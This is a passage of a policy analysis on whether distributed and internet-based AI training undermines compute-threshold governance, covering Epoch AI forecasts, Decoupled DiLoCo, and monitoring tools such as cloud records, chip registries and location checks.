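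BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B had announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. A 70-day contest to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters followed. Contestants took the current best version, trained it further on their own and submitted the result, which replaced the old version if its error was clearly lower. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the winning model averaged 62.3% on eleven tests, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. The next model in the series has 110 billion parameters, and greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting version with random weights.

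The compute used in the contest is hard to count because there was no joint run and the organizers prescribed neither the data nor the length of training. Applying the 6ND rule would require information from every contestant whose version became part of the winner. Contestants were also free to train on text from larger models.

### What extra sites cost

Low-communication training becomes less efficient per FLOP as the number of sites grows, because copies of the model diverge when they train separately. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, using models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tuning the settings for each method separately. Douillard and colleagues had found that eight copies did better than ordinary training. With this more careful tuning, eight copies did worse at every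 model size, though the penalty in loss shrank from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% for the largest. Two copies did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters.

A 1.1% difference in loss matters because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Epoch AI estimates from the same results that training across eight sites instead of one takes about 1.5 times the compute for equal quality. In the ordinary runs, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times the compute and lowered the loss by 5.4%. At that rate, 1.1% is worth roughly 1.3 times the compute, so 1.5 may be a little high for larger models. Epoch extends its estimate to 10,000 sites and gets a sixfold increase in compute, though nobody has tested anything near that number of sites.

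This inefficiency slightly helps regulators, because a developer who needs extra FLOP to reach a given ability will cross a compute threshold with a weaker model than a developer with one cluster would.

### Whether internet training can catch up

In December 2025 Epoch AI put the gap between the largest internet runs and frontier runs such as xAI's Grok 4 at about 1,000 times in training compute. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about 5-fold, so the gap was closing by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued, it would close in

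ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5.0 years

or around the end of 2030. Epoch gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. Either figure lands so close to the end of the decade that the trends alone are a poor reason to rule out catching up before then.

Bandwidth isn't much of a reason either. Epoch estimates that newer compression methods would let INTELLECT-1's connections support a model eight times larger, which would take about 64 times the compute to train properly. Synchronizing in the background could raise that compute another fourfold, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

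Epoch's real doubt is about chips. Twenty Covenant peers deliver about 9 × 10^16 FLOP per second, going by their batch sizes and timings, while one of the largest AI data centres delivers about 3 × 10^20. (Epoch's article gives the Covenant network 9 × 10^17, apparently a slip, since its own estimates of room for growth fit the lower number.) To judge how far such networks could grow, Epoch uses two precedents:

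- Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.
- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

From these Epoch concludes that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the current pace could last three to six years. The second conclusion does not follow from the first. At 20-fold a year, a factor of 50 takes 1.3 years and a factor of 5,000 takes 2.8. Using the fourfold annual rate at which the gap closes gives three to six years. The correction strengthens Epoch's forecast that internet runs will not catch up with the frontier this decade. In 2.8 years the frontier would grow almost 100-fold,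 so a network that had reached Bitcoin's scale would still be about 20 times behind.

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same precedents. Long, who works at Pluralis, agrees that volunteers cannot compete, but argues that a network that pays its members could be orders of magnitude larger than any central cluster. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Contributors would earn shares in a model that nobody could copy out of the network. Nobody could switch the model off alone either, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem".

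The disagreement is about whether to measure Bitcoin in watts or in dollars. Mining equipment costs about $2 billion per gigawatt, while AI equipment costs about $30 billion by Epoch's comparison. A payment scheme as generous as Bitcoin's would therefore attract one gigawatt of AI chips rather than 17. Dollars seem the better measure, since people who join a training network have to buy or rent AI chips, and mining chips are useless for training. Covenant-72B did pay its peers, but an average of only 24 were active at a time, and the team had to lengthen its training schedule because participation was low.

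INTELLECT-1 used about 1/170 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Covenant-72B used about 1/20. A network of Covenant's size would need almost four years to reach the threshold. To reach it in 100 days, organizers would need about 270 such peers, which would cost roughly $32 million at Cruz's price. On Epoch's growth trend, a training run over the internet would pass 10^25 FLOP around March 2027, and one of about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP should have finished by now. None has appeared, but the trend is based on only a handful of projects, and nine months without a new record is too short a time to conclude that it has ended.

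## Whether frontier training still needs large, identifiable sites

Projects that train over the internet have too few chips to reach the frontier soon. The largest AI companies have the chips but struggle to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. They can instead use distributed training across multiple sites, joined by their own optical fibre. Several of the writers discussed below call this "decentralized" training.

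### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical training run spread across 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near an existing gas-fired power station with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GB200-generation Nvidia chips. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest run known at the time.

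The design keeps the ordinary training method, in which the sites exchange full updates after every step. Whether that works depends on how long a step lasts:

1. Developers can process more text per step, and so exchange updates less often, but beyond some point the extra text hardly helps. Epoch extrapolates from published research that the limit would be about 1.1 billion tokens per step.
2. The imagined model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, which makes 1.8 million steps. Over 100 days, each step lasts 4.8 seconds.
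3. Epoch lets synchronization add 5% to that, or about a quarter of a second.

The fibre forms a ring 4,800 km long, and light takes 0.024 seconds to travel round it. Sending the data takes longer. The model has 72 trillion parameters, an update needs 16 bits for each, and the links carry 6 × 10^15 bits per second:

0.024 + (72 × 10^12 × 16) / (6 × 10^15) ≈ 0.22 seconds

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and another $150 billion for the servers.

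The limit on tokens per step is the least certain number in the design. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per step. At that size, a step would last 0.27 seconds, and synchronization would take almost as long as the computation. If the extrapolation is wrong, a company could buy faster links or switch to a low-communication method such as DiLoCo, so the run would be more expensive or slower, but still possible.

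A frontier run therefore no longer needs a single enormous site, but each of the 23 sites is still very large and on a dedicated network. The smallest draws about 300 megawatts, more than seven times the power estimated earlier for a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. At Epoch's assumed efficiency, that site alone could reach 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in a week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the cluster rule in President Biden's revoked order applied above 10^20 operations per second. That rule would have covered all 23 sites.

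Runs near the legal thresholds are harder to identify. On the same hardware, 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes only about 20 megawatts, and a run the size of Grok 4 takes about 100. If either were spread over a few sites, it would be hard to tell from ordinary commercial computing by size alone. As the frontier grows and the thresholds stay fixed, more and more of the runs the law covers will be too small to spot this way.

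### What companies are building

Epoch expected companies to prefer large campuses and to link distant sites only when they had no other option. Long links add points of failure, engineers have to schedule and save work across all the sites, and builders need permits from several states. A campus is also safer if training methods change, because software written for distant sites runs on a single campus, while a method that needs heavy communication might not run across distant sites.

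Grid limits favour spreading training across several sites. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts were taking over 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they cut their use for 22 hours a year, but that capacity is scattered. Epoch forecast single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and linked sites for anything over 10 gigawatts.

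Meta's newest cluster fits the forecast so far. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of AI chips in linked buildings at New Albany, Ohio, with about a million planned. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase. Two years earlier the site was a conventional data centre that handled web traffic, so a monitor with a fixed list of AI sites would have missed it unless they noticed the conversion.

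Companies have already trained models across more than one data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published the distances involved. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart to demonstrate its software. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* forecast that Google would join four campuses in Nebraska and Iowa, the farthest about 50 miles from the others, into a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. In November, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Google and the network suppliers Cisco and Marvell were aiming to link data centres in different regions, because the largest clusters were outgrowing single data centres.

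### Decoupled DiLoCo

Interruptions are another reason, besides power, to divide a training run. Lee and colleagues report that Meta had one interruption for every 47,000 chip-hours while training its latest Muse models. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every 28 minutes, and in ordinary training one fault can hold up the whole run.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind published a version of DiLoCo meant to contain such faults. In the original method, sites worked alone for many steps but still waited for one another when they synchronized. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model without pause. The model is divided into 24 fragments, and at every step the learners send one fragment to a central program called the syncer. The syncer merges the versions it has received,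 giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the result. If a learner fails, the others continue, and it later copies an up-to-date state from one of them.

The evidence comes partly from real training and partly from simulation. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In tests on real models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

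The figures for bandwidth and resilience came from simulated runs:

- Across eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, and ordinary training needed 198.
- With 1.2 million chips and frequent faults, it spent 88% of the time on useful work, against 27% for ordinary training. The paper also gives a stronger rival, ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips after a fault, which managed 58%.

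The team's physical runs used thousands of chips. The largest models in its head-to-head comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and the comparison that used the most compute took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, half of INTELLECT-1's total. These results are good evidence that the method works across regions, but only weak evidence of how it would perform at the frontier.

Runs that mix chips of different generations, or borrow spare chips for part of their length, would complicate a monitor's work. In one experiment, access to four times the usual number of learners for part of the run shortened training by 38%. An inventory taken on the first day would have missed most of that hardware. The company would still know about it, because its syncer tracks every learner's progress.

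### Pooling chips does not create them

*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND study, examined distributed training as an opportunity for Europe, whose AI chips are spread across many clusters too small for frontier work. It found that distributed training would ease the power shortage, because requests to connect smaller sites can go through several national queues at once, and the political difficulties, because more countries would host a share. But it would not ease the chip shortage. At the start of 2026, Europe had operating capacity equal to about 123,000 H100s, against 1.4 million in the United States. Counting all capacity confirmed or likely by 2030, Europe would have the equivalent of 3.2 million and the United States at least 19.4 million.

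The same fact helps a monitor. On the assumptions used earlier for H100s, all of Europe's chips working together for 100 days would perform

123,000 × 3.5 × 10^21 ≈ 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP

which is slightly less than Grok 4 took. Whoever knows how many chips a country or company holds can put a ceiling on its largest run without knowing where the chips are. The ceiling is useful for judging who could reach the frontier. It is far too high to show whether someone has crossed a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26.

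### How serious the problem is

Dean Ball, a policy writer, saw distributed training as one more reason to give up on compute thresholds. His late 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, notes that cheaper compute is a reason to raise a threshold, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The essay also discusses proposals that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. A developer could avoid such a check by renting less than that amount from each of several companies. Ball did not expect leading American companies to do this, and he listed what nobody yet knew, including whether training could span different owners' data centres or different kinds of chip. INTELLECT-1 has since answered the first question at small scale, and Decoupled DiLoCo has answered part of the second.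 Ball would rather have governments prepare for capable AI than try to control its development, which he fears would lead developers to hide their work.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a broader objection in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). Mueller argues that "AI" is not a separate thing to govern, since it consists of the same devices, networks, data and software as the rest of computing, and concludes that proposals to govern it tend to be unworkable or to require "extraordinary centralizations of power". This argument applies poorly to frontier training, because millions of specialized chips next to power stations are easy to tell from the rest of the internet. It applies better to finding small, scattered runs, which would require monitoring a great deal of ordinary computing.

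Lennart Heim, who with Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter, thinks fears about decentralized training are overstated. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (Transformer, 2025), which he wrote with Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher, argues that only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for a frontier run, even one spread across several locations. A government could track their chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The article adds that new fibre routes are easy to track because they are big construction projects. Epoch AI likewise considers frontier compute easy to track as long as it sits in large data centres on dedicated fibre.

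The argument about fibre is weaker now because the United States already has a lot of unused cable, as Kryś and colleagues note, and a method that cuts bandwidth 200-fold needs much less new construction. Transformer itself warned that a shift to reinforcement learning could make training runs harder to follow. The argument from ownership doesn't depend on fibre or on the type of training, and it still holds for companies at the frontier.

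Kryś and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from treating distributed and decentralized training as the same thing. In distributed training, a known company coordinates the run, and a regulator can question it, fine it or order it to stop. The main effect is to help the largest companies get around power shortages and keep their lead. Decentralized training may leave regulators with nobody to question, and it also raises Long's No-Off Problem. Kryś and colleagues see benefits in decentralized training too, such as less concentrated power and training on private data that never leaves its owner. They still expect compute to matter, because low-communication methods let developers arrange chips differently but don't reduce the number they need.

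In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, Rahman (2026) concludes that a determined developer could, at extra cost, exceed current thresholds on hardware too dispersed for registration rules to catch. This is compatible with Heim's view, because Heim is discussing a dozen companies that operate openly, while Rahman is discussing a developer trying to avoid the rules.

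### Catching split workloads in cloud records

A developer without its own data centres has to rent computing power, which leaves records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose using these records to detect compute structuring, in which a developer splits a training run into jobs that each fall below the legal threshold. Cloud companies would flag a job as possible training if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeded a set limit. The limit on operations would be far below the legal threshold so that it catches parts of a split run. Software would then add up the operations of a customer's jobs that follow one another, or that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. A total above the legal threshold would trigger an inspection.

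Training is difficult to disguise under this scheme because a customer can add irrelevant activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training requires. Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method fails, where parts of a run can train while exchanging almost no data. They thought this unlikely, partly because the experiments they knew of had reached only a billion parameters with about 500 times less communication than usual. Covenant-72B has since reached 72.7 billion parameters with about 4,400 times less communication. The method may still work for frontier models, which are much larger and would have more data to exchange, but with a smaller margin than before.

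The proposal also rests on assumptions, not on a trial with real workloads. It requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and pool their records, across borders if necessary. Kryś and colleagues complained in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly. The proposal does not cover companies that train in their own data centres.

### Other ways to see a training run

Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. He rated 20 possible mechanisms by how soon anyone could use them. The table combines his ratings with the measures Rahman recommends.

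| Means | Status | What it intrudes on |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Exist for billing; sharing them with regulators is mostly a proposal | Customers' identities and usage, but not their code or data |
| Purchase and customs data | Exist | Companies' investment plans |
| Forensic accounting | Ordinary audits exist; searches for hidden training are a proposal | A company's complete finances |
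| Electricity metering | Exists at each facility | Little, until someone asks what the power is for |
| Whistleblowers | Exist, with some legal protection | Little routine surveillance, but trade secrets may leak |
| Site inspections | Technically possible now; regular ones are a proposal | Premises and confidential work |
| Chip registry | Proposal, feasible soon | Every sale and transfer of a chip |
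| Location checks | Proposal, feasible soon | The whereabouts of each chip, continuously |
| Meters inside chips | Proposal, needs research | The computation itself |

A registry would track each advanced chip from factory to scrapyard, and it would work the same way whether a training run used one site or fifty. It is practical because fewer than two dozen plants made such chips in 2023, though Ansari warns that production may not stay this concentrated. A registry would be less useful for monitoring runs like Pluralis-8B, which used mostly consumer graphics cards, unless it also covered those cards, which would mean registering hardware in private homes.

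Registered owners can move chips, so some proposals add a location check. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is within 150 km of the server. The check doesn't show what the chip is doing. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years.

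Electricity meters can show that a building is busy, but they don't identify its chips. Software has recognized AI training from power, network and chip-use data with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Accuracy falls when a training run spans several cloud companies. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for monitoring based on power data alone.

Whistleblowers and inspectors can discover facts that meters don't record, such as whether jobs at several sites contribute to the same model. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Such protection helps most at large companies, where many people know about a training run, and least in a small group whose members all want to keep it secret. Inspectors need a site to visit, and each visit takes skilled staff, so inspections work best after records or a tip have narrowed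 the search.

Meters built into chips would address dispersed training most directly, because they would count operations wherever the chips were. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Some designs would also let an outside authority slow or disable a chip whose licence had expired, and Ansari expects many governments to find it unacceptable for a foreign authority to have that power.
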